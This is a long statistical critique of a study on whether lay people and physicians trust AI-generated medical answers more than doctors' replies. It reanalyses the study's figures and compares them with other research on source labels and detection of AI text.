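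An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two groups is too small to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then runs two tests, one for each direction, to see whether the data rule out anything larger. The researcher can call the groups equivalent only if both tests succeed. Another way to get the same result is to check whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval, a range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, lies inside the chosen limits.

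Shekar and colleagues did not report an equivalence test, but their figures allow a rough one. They adjusted their p-values with the sequential Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three, the next by two and the largest by one, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. (This is why 0.156 appears twice in the trustworthiness row.) The adjusted p-value of 0.0050 for high-accuracy AI answers against doctors' replies was therefore about 0.0017 before adjustment. A gap of 0.41 points with that p-value implies a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) of about 0.13.

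If the other comparisons were about equally precise, the 90 percent confidence interval for the trust gap between low-accuracy AI answers and doctors' replies runs from roughly 0 to 0.42 points in favor of the AI. Calling the two equivalent would mean treating a gap of 0.42 as too small to matter. That would be inconsistent with treating the study's main positive finding on trust, the 0.41-point lead of the high-accuracy AI answers, as an important preference.

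Because the lower end of the interval is about zero, participants probably did not trust the low-accuracy AI answers much less than the doctors' replies. That is worrying if the doctors' replies were good, even if participants did not trust the two equally. The lay ratings cannot show how good those replies were.

The interval for the two groups of AI answers is almost the same, from about 0 to 0.41 points in favor of the high-accuracy ones. The experiment was too small to tell whether participants barely reacted to the lower accuracy or marked the low-accuracy answers down as much as the doctors' replies. If the true gap is 0.20 points, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in three, even before adjusting for multiple comparisons. Brysbaert and Stevens note that the usual target is 80 percent.

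Recruiting more participants would have helped only up to a point. Brysbaert and Stevens explain that when a sample of people responds to a sample of texts, as in this experiment, the number of texts limits what can be detected. With 1,000 participants, the researchers would have known very precisely how people rated these 30 low-accuracy answers, but they would still have been unsure whether another 30 would have scored the same. For reaction-time experiments, where effects are often tiny, Brysbaert and Stevens recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example 40 people responding to 40 items each. Experiment 2 had about 320 per type of answer. The recommendation does not apply directly to opinion ratings, but a larger set of answers would clearly have been useful.

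Some descriptions of the result go further than "similar". In the preprint, Shekar and colleagues write in a heading that low-accuracy AI answers "are deemed more trustworthy", although they acknowledge in the text below it that the difference was not significant. DHInsights reported that participants preferred the AI's advice and that "this preference held up even when the AI's guidance was incorrect". For low-accuracy answers, the preference was statistically reliable only for ease of understanding, not for trust, validity or completeness.

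A more sensitive test would use the physicians' numerical scores instead of reducing them to "high" and "low", and check whether lay people trust an answer more when physicians score it higher. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a small, similar study of newer models. Five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 questions of the kind patients ask online. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models, with ChatGPT scoring highest for accuracy, while the lay people rated all three favorably and about the same.

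The results for individual questions were more mixed. Lay participants trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians had rated them more accurate, so they were somewhat sensitive to quality. But they found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians had rated them more accurate and complete. Ten raters with an average age of about 25 are too few for firm conclusions. Still, the pattern is similar to the one in Experiment 2, where lay ratings were generous and only weakly related to differences that physicians could see.

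### What participants said they would do next

The three remaining items asked participants to put themselves in the patient's place.

| | Doctors' replies | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Overall p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching further | 3.94 (1.17) | 3.65 (1.35) | 3.88 (1.21) | 0.10 |
| Following the advice | 3.68 (1.20) | 4.00 (1.02) | 3.85 (1.14) | 0.094 |
| Seeking care | 3.42 (1.31) | 3.56 (1.24) | 3.66 (1.28) | 0.26 |

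None of the three ratings differed significantly by type of answer, so Shekar and colleagues did not compare the answer types in pairs. The largest gap was between high-accuracy AI answers and doctors' replies on following the advice (d of about 0.29). The researchers interpret this result as "demonstrating a relatively equal tendency to follow the advice", again treating a nonsignificant difference as equality.

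Shekar and colleagues make much stronger claims in the abstract. They write that participants showed "a high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice" in the low-accuracy answers and would "incorrectly seek unnecessary medical attention" because of them. They call this reaction "comparable with, if not stronger than" the reaction to the doctors' replies.

The first statement has some basis, because participants' average rating of 3.85 on a scale of 1 to 5 is close to "agree", which means they were fairly willing to follow the low-accuracy advice. The researchers called this advice "potentially harmful", but nobody had rated the answers for harm. Participants also leaned towards looking for more information after every type of answer. They did so more after a low-accuracy AI answer (3.88) than after a high-accuracy one (3.65), although that difference could be chance. The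 abstract does not mention that patients have some protection if they check a flawed answer before acting on it.

The statement about unnecessary care has much less support, because the researchers did not ask the physicians to judge whether the patient needed to see a doctor.

Seeking care would have been sensible in several of the published examples. The person asking about lung surgery had, or believed they had, air trapped under the skin. The doctor who answered the question about headaches after a brain injury recommended an evaluation and added "the sooner the better", so a participant who agreed to seek medical attention was following the doctor's advice. The AI answer about marijuana and heart medication also suggests talking to a healthcare provider. When an answer recommends a visit, the items on following the advice and seeking care partly measure the same thing.

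The study also had no baseline, because the researchers asked participants about seeking care only after showing them the answer. The ratings therefore cannot establish the abstract's claim that participants would seek care "as a result of the response". Some may have decided to see a doctor as soon as they read the question. A high rating can also reflect distrust, because a reader who doubts an answer has a good reason to ask a doctor. The slightly higher average for low-accuracy AI answers (3.66, against 3.56 for high-accuracy ones) would fit that explanation as well as the one in the abstract.

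In these three items, participants had to imagine consulting their own doctor, so "this response" naturally meant the doctor's response. The average of 3.85 therefore shows how willing people were to follow low-accuracy advice that they imagined coming from their doctor. It is very little evidence of whether they would follow the same advice from a chatbot.

The instruction may have affected the other ratings too. Participants went through the eight items ten times, so they had read the words "your doctor" three times by the second answer at the latest. Some may have concluded that doctors had written all the answers and therefore rated them as more trustworthy and valid. This would have raised the ratings of all three types of answer, so it cannot easily explain the gaps between them, but it makes the high averages harder to interpret as trust in the text alone. A more neutral instruction,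 such as asking participants to imagine they had posted the question online, would have avoided both problems.

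## Guessing the source and being told it

Participants in Experiment 2 could still have guessed who wrote each answer, and a guess might affect trust much as a label does. Experiment 1 measured how accurate such guesses were, and Experiment 3 tested the effect of a label.

### Doctor or "AI text generator"?

The 98 participants in Experiment 1 each read ten question-and-answer pairs, making 980 guesses in total, or about 327 for each type of answer. Shekar and colleagues report that participants named the right source for 50 percent of the doctors' answers, 53 percent of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50 percent of the low-accuracy AI answers.

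Participants chose "doctor" for 50 percent of the doctors' replies, 47 percent of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50 percent of the low-accuracy ones. People who could recognize a doctor's writing would have chosen "doctor" more often when a doctor had written the answer. Participants were right about 51 percent of the time on average. Always choosing "AI" would have been right about 67 percent of the time, because two-thirds of the answers came from AI.

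The 53 percent accuracy is compatible with guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 327 answers would get 163.5 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(327 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 9. An accuracy of 53 percent means about 173 right answers, which is roughly 10 more than that average, or a little over one standard deviation. Coin tosses would miss the average by at least that much in more than a quarter of attempts.

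The same arithmetic gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 48 to 58 percent, so participants may have been slightly better than chance at spotting these answers. The true interval is probably wider, because the guesses were not fully independent. Consistent differences between people and between answers account for about 17 percent of the variation in whether a guess was right. Most readers may therefore have misjudged some answers and easily identified others, which an average of 50 percent would not show.

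Shekar and colleagues concluded that people could not tell the three types of answer apart, partly because participants' accuracy in guessing the source did not differ significantly between types (p = 0.65). That test cannot support the conclusion, because participants who were right 90 percent of the time on all three types would also have shown no difference. The better evidence is that accuracy was close to 50 percent for each type.

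Participants were fairly confident in their guesses about the source, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. On a scale of 1 to 5, their average confidence for doctors' replies was 3.94 when they guessed correctly and 3.98 when they guessed wrong. The averages were 3.78 and 3.77 for high-accuracy AI answers, and 3.94 and 4.02 for low-accuracy ones. These figures come from the preprint's statistical table, and two of them differ slightly in its text.

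Shekar and colleagues also infer that participants saw the AI answers as "remarkably similar" to the doctors'. That goes too far, because participants found the AI answers easier to understand. They evidently noticed a difference but could not tell from it whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. For example, one reader might attribute a misspelling to a hurried doctor and another to a faulty program.

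### Detection in other studies

Lay people were better at guessing the source in an early test of ChatGPT. For *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) took ten patients' questions and one health care provider's replies from medical records. In January 2023 they asked ChatGPT to answer the same questions at about the same length. They corrected the provider's typing errors and deleted ChatGPT's suggestions to consult a provider, which removed two obvious clues.

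The 392 American participants correctly identified 65.1 percent of the provider's replies and 65.5 percent of the chatbot's. They got 2,560 of 3,920 guesses right, 600 more than expected from random guessing. The standard deviation for random guessing is about 31, so the difference is far larger than chance would explain. Accuracy on individual questions ranged from 49 to 85.7 percent, so the average is a poor guide to accuracy on any one of them.

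Several differences could explain why these participants outperformed those in the MIT study. Nov and colleagues paid a bonus of up to $3 for correct guesses, on top of a $2 fee, and told participants that exactly half of the replies came from a chatbot. Participants may also have learned to recognize the single provider's style. The AI systems differed too, and the two studies don't show which of these differences mattered.

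*Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) tested whether people are better at telling who wrote medical advice when they know the illness or have practiced spotting AI text. The 252 participants, all in the UK, read advice about diabetes or back pain, written either by verified medical professionals on Reddit or by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early ChatGPT period. About half had the condition or lived with someone who did. About half of all participants received training, in which they judged three practice replies, learned whether they had judged correctly, and saw notes on habits such as repeating details from the question.

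Shulman and colleagues found little evidence that people could identify the author of a reply, and neither experience nor training had a detectable effect. Results differed between diabetes and back pain. Participants' written explanations suggest that they used unreliable clues, particularly for diabetes. But each person judged only three replies in the main task, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from training.

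People may also assume a human author unless something prompts them to consider AI. *Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification* (2026) reports a randomized, double-blind study in which 519 medical professionals and relatives of young patients tried to identify the source of asthma education materials. Of those who read expert-written material, 80.6 percent identified it correctly, compared with 7.3 percent of those who read AI material. The correct choice for AI material was the vague option "other tools", which may not have made people think of AI. Professionals did no better than families, with about 32 percent right in each group.

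Other professionals have usually recognized AI answers. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (2025), physicians correctly identified 78 percent of clinicians' answers to questions about radiation treatment and 72 percent of a language model's. Three evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of advice about medicines, each recognized at least 69 of the 70 chatbot answers. Length was a large clue, since the chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77. In the radiation study too, physicians were less likely to recognize a clinician's answer if it was long.

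These results suggest that how well people can spot AI answers depends heavily on the texts they see. The AI answers in the MIT study were about as short as the doctors' replies, so readers could not use length to tell them apart. A current chatbot that gives long answers may be easier to recognize, unless its user asks it to be brief.

### The three labels in Experiment 3

Each of the 100 participants in Experiment 3 read a random mix of all three types of answer under a single label. The "doctor" label was therefore false for about two-thirds of the answers, the "AI" label was false for about a third, and the "doctor assisted by AI" label was false for all of them.

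The table gives the average trust ratings and the p-value of the overall test for a difference between the labels.

| Actual answer | Label: "doctor" | Label: "AI" | Label: "doctor assisted by AI" | Overall p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' replies | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 | 0.022 |
| High-accuracy AI answers | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 | 0.0042 |
| Low-accuracy AI answers | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 | 0.49 |

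Each type of answer got its highest rating under the "doctor" label. High-accuracy AI answers got significantly higher ratings with that label than with "AI" (p = 0.013) or "doctor assisted by AI" (p = 0.010). The doctors' replies got significantly higher ratings with it than with "doctor assisted by AI" (p = 0.021), but the difference from "AI" was not significant (p = 0.20).

These results are less secure than they look. Participants answered eight items about each of three types of answer, which gives 24 overall tests, and only the two on trust shown above were significant. Even if labels had no effect, 24 independent tests would produce about one false positive on average, and two or more about a third of the time. Extending the researchers' method of adjusting p-values to all 24 tests raises 0.0042 to about 0.10 and 0.022 to about 0.51, so neither result remains significant.

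That correction may be too strict. Both significant results concern trust, the item one would most expect a source label to affect. If the researchers had named trust in advance as their main outcome, the correction would have covered only three tests, and both results would have remained significant, with adjusted p-values of about 0.013 and 0.044. But they do not name a main outcome in the preprint, so a reader cannot be sure that trust would have been singled out if another item had shown the effect.

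### What 33 people per label can show

Each label went to about 33 people, who together gave roughly 110 trust ratings for each type of answer. Several ratings from one person are less informative than the same number from different people, because a few generous raters in one group would raise its averages for all three types of answer.

The ratings contain a hint of this problem. Participants also rated how well they understood each patient's question, which should hardly depend on who answered it. For the questions behind the high-accuracy AI answers, the "doctor" group averaged 4.18 and the "AI" group 3.77. This 0.41-point gap is almost as large as the 0.45-point gap in trust. It was not statistically significant and probably arose by chance, but it shows how much groups of this size can differ without any plausible effect of the label.

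The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.16 points for the gap in trust, so the true effect of the "doctor" label on high-accuracy AI answers could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8 points. An experiment this precise has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap only if it is about 0.45 points or larger. Small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because a modest effect reaches significance only when random error makes it look larger.

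The labels made no significant difference for low-accuracy answers, so Shekar and colleagues propose a "synergistic effect" in which a doctor's name raises trust only when the answer is also accurate. To show this, they would have needed to test whether the label's effect was larger for high-accuracy answers (0.45 points) than for low-accuracy ones (0.16 points), but they report no such test. The low-accuracy figure is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or close to half a point.

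The questionnaire may also have weakened the effect of the labels, because it kept Experiment 2's instruction to imagine asking "your doctor". People in the "AI" group read that AI had given the answers, and then read this instruction up to 30 times.

### Larger tests of the label

Much larger experiments confirm that people trust the same medical text less when they think AI wrote it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two, with 1,050 and 1,230 participants. Everyone read the same four exchanges, on quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The researchers generated the answers with ChatGPT, and a physician edited and checked them. The only difference was whether participants were told that the answers came from a human physician, AI, or both together.

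In the first experiment, participants rated the "human" advice as more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) than the "AI" advice, but no easier to understand. The second experiment, with a sample that matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, repeated these results. Participants were also less willing to follow advice when they believed AI was involved (d ≥ 0.31).

These effects are small, but Reis and colleagues had at least 350 people per label, enough to measure them well. The 0.45-point gap in the MIT study corresponds to a d of about 0.59, roughly twice as large. The effect sizes are not strictly comparable, because Reis and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over four exchanges, but we would expect such a difference if the smaller MIT study had overestimated the effect.

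At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, and about 19 percent did so in both the "human" and "AI" groups. Saving a link may show only curiosity, but the similar rates suggest that lower trust in advice labeled as AI does not always keep people away from the service.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) describes the nurse experiment that Dolan reported on. In it, 1,502 American adults saw advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the advice's credibility at an average of 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two AI sources was not significant, so describing an AI system as a medical specialist did not make its advice more credible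 to participants.

Landrum and colleagues also varied the advice. In a scenario about chest discomfort, some participants read the expected advice to seek emergency care, while others read that acid reflux was the more likely cause and that the patient should manage it. Both versions were medically accurate for the case described. Across this scenario and one about diet, participants rated expected advice 3.46 and surprising advice 3.12, a gap of 0.34 points. The gap between the human nurse and the AI sources was similar, at 0.32 to 0.40 points.

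Surprising advice lost more credibility in the chest-pain scenario (0.48 points) than in the dietary one (0.20). Readers in the MIT study may likewise have rated doctors lower for contradicting a patient's premise, as in the reply about lung surgery. Landrum told Dolan that the experiment did not test whether people can tell when AI advice is wrong.

### Preferring AI text while trusting a doctor's name

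Reis and colleagues and Landrum and colleagues kept the text the same for every source, so their results do not conflict with the preference for AI answers in Experiment 2. A rating can be thought of as a sum:

rating = starting level + effect of the text + effect of the stated source

AI answers can get higher ratings when they are clearer, longer or warmer than a doctor's. Labeling them as AI can then lower those ratings, because readers learn things from a doctor's name that they can't learn from the text, such as that the author has medical training. Reis and colleagues suggest that people also associate physicians with care and respect, and may doubt that AI takes their individual circumstances into account.

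To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary both the real author and the stated one. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) did this with 65 questions from the 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues. It analyzed ratings from 1,454 people, who each read one answer by ChatGPT or by a physician on Reddit, with a true or false author label. Average trust was lowest for physicians' answers labeled as a chatbot's (2.76) and highest for chatbot answers labeled as a physician's (3.94). With true labels, chatbot answers averaged 3.58 and physicians' answers 3.12.

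*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey with a similar design at Duke University's health system. The 1,455 participants were members of a patient advisory committee, and nearly all were current or former patients. The messages concerned a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Participants were 0.30 points more satisfied with replies written by AI than with those written by humans, but 0.13 points less satisfied when a note named AI as the author than when it named a human.

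The next table compares the studies on 5-point scales. The last column compares AI text labeled "AI" with human text labeled as human. This comparison comes closest to a real choice between a chatbot and a doctor.

| Study and measure | Gain from AI text | Gain from a human label | AI's lead when both labels are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues, trust, high-accuracy AI | 0.32 | 0.37 | −0.05 |
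| Shekar and colleagues, trust, low-accuracy AI | 0.00 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| Ruben and colleagues, trust | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Cavalier and colleagues, satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The MIT study's figures are averages over the "doctor" and "AI" groups. When the labels were true, participants trusted doctors' replies slightly more than either kind of AI answer (4.15, against 4.10 and 3.93). These gaps are too small for an experiment of this size to show which source people trusted more, but they don't support the headline that people trust AI over doctors.

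AI kept its lead in the other two studies, where the text made more difference than the label. This may be partly because of how the doctors wrote. In the study by Ruben and colleagues, research assistants who did not know the sources judged the physicians' answers less reassuring and much more rushed than the chatbot's. Those answers were forum replies, as in the MIT study. Cavalier and colleagues had physicians write as they normally would to patients, but the AI replies tended to be longer, and the study used only three pairs of replies, so another three might have produced a different gap.

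Length does not fully explain why people trust AI answers more. For *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), Sun, Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers about as long as those of human professionals, then had two researchers check them for harmful content. In a survey of 142 people, most of them under 25, participants trusted the AI text more, but they also trusted text more when it had a human label, whoever wrote it. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in a laboratory study of 40 people.

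Cavalier and colleagues also included unlabeled messages. Satisfaction with these was about the same as for messages with a human label, and higher than for those with an AI label. The researchers suggest that people assume a human wrote a message unless told otherwise, which fits the asthma study. If so, the unlabeled ratings in Experiment 2 may partly reflect trust in a doctor who participants assumed had written the answers. In the MIT data, unlabeled high-accuracy AI answers averaged 4.26 for trust, between the 4.10 they received when labeled "AI" and the 4.55 they received when labeled "doctor". These averages come from different groups of people, so they can't confirm the explanation.

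### Does a doctor's involvement restore trust?

Participants showed no sign of preferring answers labelled "doctor assisted by AI", though Shekar and colleagues had expected that the combination might offer the best of both. High-accuracy AI answers averaged 4.10 under both that label and the "AI" label, and doctors' replies received their lowest rating, 3.75, under the combined label.

The larger experiments had similar results. In the first one by Reis and colleagues, advice from a human and AI together scored no better for reliability or empathy than advice from AI alone. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated physicians who used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. All of these physicians were rated less competent, trustworthy and empathetic than a physician whose description did not mention AI. Even administrative use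 lowered average trust from 3.88 to 3.66.

A survey of 3,000 American adults seems to contradict this. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Participants chose six times between two versions of the visit, with details that varied at random. They were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present.

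The difference probably comes from what participants were able to compare. Every visit in the survey by Bracic and colleagues involved AI, so participants could not choose a doctor working without it. They also saw the two visits side by side, which makes a missing clinician hard to overlook, whereas participants in the label experiments saw only one source. A clinician in the room may also mean more to people than a line of text saying that a doctor was involved.

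Participants in the survey were also told how well the AI performed, which the labels in Experiment 3 did not show. Compared with an AI that did worse than a general practitioner, one that did equally well raised the chance of choosing a visit by 19.1 points, about as much as a clinician's presence did. An AI that outperformed specialists raised it by 32.5 points. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, added 11.1 points. The choices were hypothetical, and patients seldom have such clear information about accuracy. Still, the results suggest that people care a good deal about whether medical AI is right, even if they struggle to judge that from the text of an answer.

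## How physicians rated the same answers, blinded and unblinded

Physicians are better able than lay people to tell from the text whether a medical answer is right. In the last part of their study, Shekar and colleagues had physicians rate both the doctors' replies and the AI answers. To find out whether experts had biases of their own, the researchers told some of the physicians the source of each answer and did not tell the others.

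### Two panels of physicians

The unblinded panel was three of the four physicians who had already graded the 150 AI answers. They then graded the doctors' 150 replies to the same questions, knowing that doctors had written them.

The blinded panel consisted of six other general physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco. Each rated one answer to each of the 150 questions without knowing who had written it. The researchers randomly split the questions in half and made two mirrored sets.

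| | First 75 questions | Other 75 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Set A (three physicians) | Doctors' replies | AI answers |
| Set B (three other physicians) | AI answers | Doctors' replies |

This is a good design. Every answer gets three ratings, and no physician sees two answers to the same question. If the physicians with set A are stricter, they lower the scores of 75 answers from doctors and 75 from AI by about the same amount, so neither source gains an advantage.

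The design also avoids two weaknesses of the lay experiments, in which the three types of answer came with different questions and the researchers had sorted only the AI answers by accuracy. In the physician experiment, doctors and AI answered the same 150 questions, and the physicians saw every answer. The blinded ratings are therefore the study's fairest comparison of doctors and AI, although the panel had only six members.

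### The three scales

The physicians gave each answer one of three marks for accuracy, strength and completeness.

| Points | Accuracy | Strength | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes: everything is accurate and up to date | Very definitive: one conclusive piece of advice or next step | Yes: very thorough, relevant to the patient, nothing superfluous |
| 2 | Maybe: debatable or very dependent on the situation | Neutral: several options to choose from | Maybe: mostly thorough, with some gaps or unnecessary information |
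| 1 | No: includes inaccurate information | Very passive | No: large gaps or a lot of irrelevant information |

On the physicians' form, the strength marks are 1, 0 and −1. The researchers must have converted them to 3, 2 and 1, because the average totals they report would otherwise be impossible. Each answer's total on each scale is the sum of three physicians' marks, so it falls between 3 and 9.

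A good answer may have to be tentative when the evidence is limited, so a high strength score doesn't indicate quality. Completeness is closer to a measure of quality. Padding and gaps both lower the completeness score, so an answer can't score high just by being long.

### The scores

The table gives the average totals, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| | Doctors' replies | AI answers | Doctors' lead | p-value |
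|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blinded panel** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 8.24 (0.93) | 8.11 (0.96) | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Strength | 7.73 (1.32) | 7.65 (1.31) | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Completeness | 7.43 (1.48) | 7.23 (1.56) | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| **Unblinded panel** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 8.12 (1.58) | 7.00 (0.90) | 1.12 | less than 0.0001 |
| Strength | 7.60 (1.48) | 7.13 (1.19) | 0.47 | 0.003 |
| Completeness | 7.29 (1.59) | 6.29 (1.37) | 1.00 | less than 0.0001 |

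The blinded physicians scored the doctors' replies slightly higher on every scale, but none of the differences was statistically significant. That alone would not show that the two sources were equally accurate, but the figures also imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the accuracy gap that runs from 0.35 points in the doctors' favor to 0.08 points in the AI's. Even a gap of 0.35 points is only about an eighth of a point per physician. These six raters therefore found the two sources close in accuracy, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence for the lay participants' "similar" ratings of low-accuracy AI answers and doctors' replies.

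However, an answer with a trivial slip and one with a dangerous mistake both get a "no" on this scale, so two sources could score the same for accuracy but differ in how much harm they might do.

The blinded scores also show that physicians judged the other doctors' replies mostly accurate, which the lay ratings could not establish. The replies' accuracy total of 8.24 is 2.75 per physician, so between 75 and 87 percent of the marks must have been "yes", depending on how the rest were split between "maybe" and "no". These high scores make it more worrying that lay participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' replies. However, lay participants saw only 30 of the 150 replies, and those 30 may not have been typical.

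The doctors' replies and the AI answers both scored lower for completeness than for accuracy. The doctors' scores fit Hedrih's point about forum replies, but the shared pattern may mean that the completeness scale was harder to score well on.

Physicians who knew the source scored the AI answers much lower than the doctors' replies. The accuracy gap was 1.12 points, roughly what would result if one of the three physicians had marked every AI answer one step lower than the doctor's reply.

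To test whether the gap between doctors and AI differed between the two panels, Shekar and colleagues used a two-way analysis of variance. The quantity it tests is called the interaction, and for accuracy it is:

(8.12 − 7.00) − (8.24 − 8.11) = 1.12 − 0.13 = 0.99

| | Gap, unblinded | Gap, blinded | Interaction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.12 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.0000001 |
| Strength | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.083 |
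| Completeness | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.0011 |

The interaction was significant for accuracy and completeness but not for strength. The gap in strength scores was significant in one group and not in the other, but that does not prove that the groups differ.

### The abstract and the headlines

The AI answers did not score higher than the doctors' replies in any of these six comparisons. The abstract's claim that experts as well as nonexperts found the AI answers "more thorough and accurate" is therefore wrong about the physicians. The blinded panel found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness, and the unblinded panel found the doctors' replies clearly better on both.

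The mistake may come from confusing two comparisons. The blinded panel rated the AI answers higher than the unblinded panel did (8.11 against 7.00 for accuracy), and the preprint's abstract reports this correctly just before the faulty sentence. A writer or editor could easily have mistaken this difference between two panels' ratings of the AI answers for a difference between the AI's answers and the doctors'.

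The abstract also gets the direction of the bias wrong. It describes experts as biased because they found the AI answers better, but in the results section Shekar and colleagues describe "a bias presented by experts against AI-generated responses".

In November 2025, DHInsights reported that participants had found the AI answers more thorough and easier to understand than the physicians' replies, which is a defensible description of the lay participants' views. The January 2026 coverage went further, probably because of the abstract, and said that medical experts had also preferred the AI answers. In fact, physicians who did not know which answers came from AI rated the two sources about equally, and other physicians who did know rated the doctors' replies higher.

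### Were the physicians biased against AI?

On average, the unblinded panel rated the doctors' replies only 0.12 to 0.13 points lower on each scale than the blinded panel did, but it rated the AI answers 1.11 points lower for accuracy, 0.51 for strength and 0.94 for completeness. This difference favors the researchers' explanation, because if the unblinded physicians had simply been stricter, they should have rated the doctors' replies lower by about as much.

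But the researchers did not assign physicians to the two panels at random. They reused three people who had already graded the AI answers and recruited six new ones, so the panels may have differed in ways that affected ratings of the AI answers more than ratings of the doctors' answers. For example, one physician might mark an answer "maybe" whenever it depends on the patient's circumstances, while another might accept it as accurate because it includes that caveat. Several of the published AI answers are hedged in this way, including the one about marijuana and heart medication, which begins with a statement that there is no definitive answer. If hedging was more common in the AI answers, a panel that used "maybe" freely would have marked them down more, whether or not they were labeled.

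The standard deviations also suggest that the panels used the scale differently. On the doctors' replies, the panels' average accuracy scores were similar, but the unblinded panel's totals were much more spread out (1.58 against 0.93). A spread that wide could arise if about three-quarters of the replies got a perfect 9 and the rest averaged a little over 5. The blinded panel must have given fewer very low totals. The difference might be because the unblinded panel knew that a doctor had written the replies, or because the physicians graded differently.

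The two groups also graded the answers in different orders. The unblinded physicians graded all the AI answers first, so they had already read every question and an AI answer to it when they graded the doctors' replies. The blinded physicians read the two kinds mixed together. People often judge an item partly by comparison with others they have just seen, so physicians may have rated AI answers differently in a separate batch than in a mixed one.

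It is also unclear who the blinded physicians thought had written the answers. Shekar and colleagues do not report asking them to guess, and the doctors' replies kept the odd openings that HealthTap adds, which could have revealed their source. The supplement contains only one form for physicians, headed as a request to validate AI-generated responses. The researchers may have reworded it for the blinded panel. If they did not, the panel would have thought AI wrote every answer, and a bias against AI should have lowered the scores of both kinds of answer, but both scored well.

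### Nine people and 600 scores

The p-value of 0.0000001 for the accuracy interaction overstates how certain the difference between the panels is. The researchers calculated it by treating the 600 totals (150 questions, two sources and two panels) as independent evidence, although only nine people produced them. They used simpler tests that ignore differences between raters, instead of the mixed-effects model from the lay experiments.

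Suppose the researchers had picked three of the nine physicians at random and told only those three the source of each answer. There are 84 ways to choose three from nine. If knowing the source made no difference, those three would have the largest gaps between their ratings of the doctors' and AI answers in one draw out of 84, or about 1.2 percent of the time. So even the clearest possible result would have a p-value of about 0.012, or 0.024 if a gap in the opposite direction would also have counted. Adding physicians would lower this minimum, but adding questions would not.

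With only three physicians on a panel, one person can also have a large influence on the average. If one unblinded physician had marked the AI answers 1.1 points lower than the doctors' replies on average, and the other two had seen no difference, the panel's accuracy gap would have been almost exactly the one reported. A table of each physician's average marks would show whether one person produced the gap.

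The result is therefore a reasonable lead for further research, but Shekar and colleagues overstate it when they describe it in their results as "confirming" a bias.

### Bias or vigilance

Even if knowing the source lowered the scores, the physicians may have been fair, because the blinded scores may have been too generous. A physician who knows that a language model wrote an answer has good reason to check each statement, because such models produce fluent errors. For example, a physician reading quickly could accept the hedged answer about lung surgery without noticing that the operation does not treat the condition.

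Medical training does not fully protect against such errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which physicians scored lower on diagnostic reasoning when the AI suggestions available to them contained deliberate mistakes. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post about an experiment in which physicians assessed chest X-rays, notes that doctors will not use AI advice they distrust, but that trusting it blindly could lead to medical errors.

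To tell bias from vigilance, researchers would need to establish each answer's accuracy independently, for instance by checking it against clinical guidelines. They could then show the same answers to physicians under randomly assigned labels. If an "AI" label lowered the scores of wrong answers only, it would be making physicians more careful. If it lowered the scores of correct and wrong answers equally, it would be fair to call the effect bias.

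### Other evidence on labels and physicians

The unblinded panel's low scores fit what Medical Economics calls "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after being told it is more accurate. Roughly 75 percent of studies of the effect have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

A recent randomized study of internal medicine faculty had a different result, reported in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (October 2026). The physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought it came from AI or a human.

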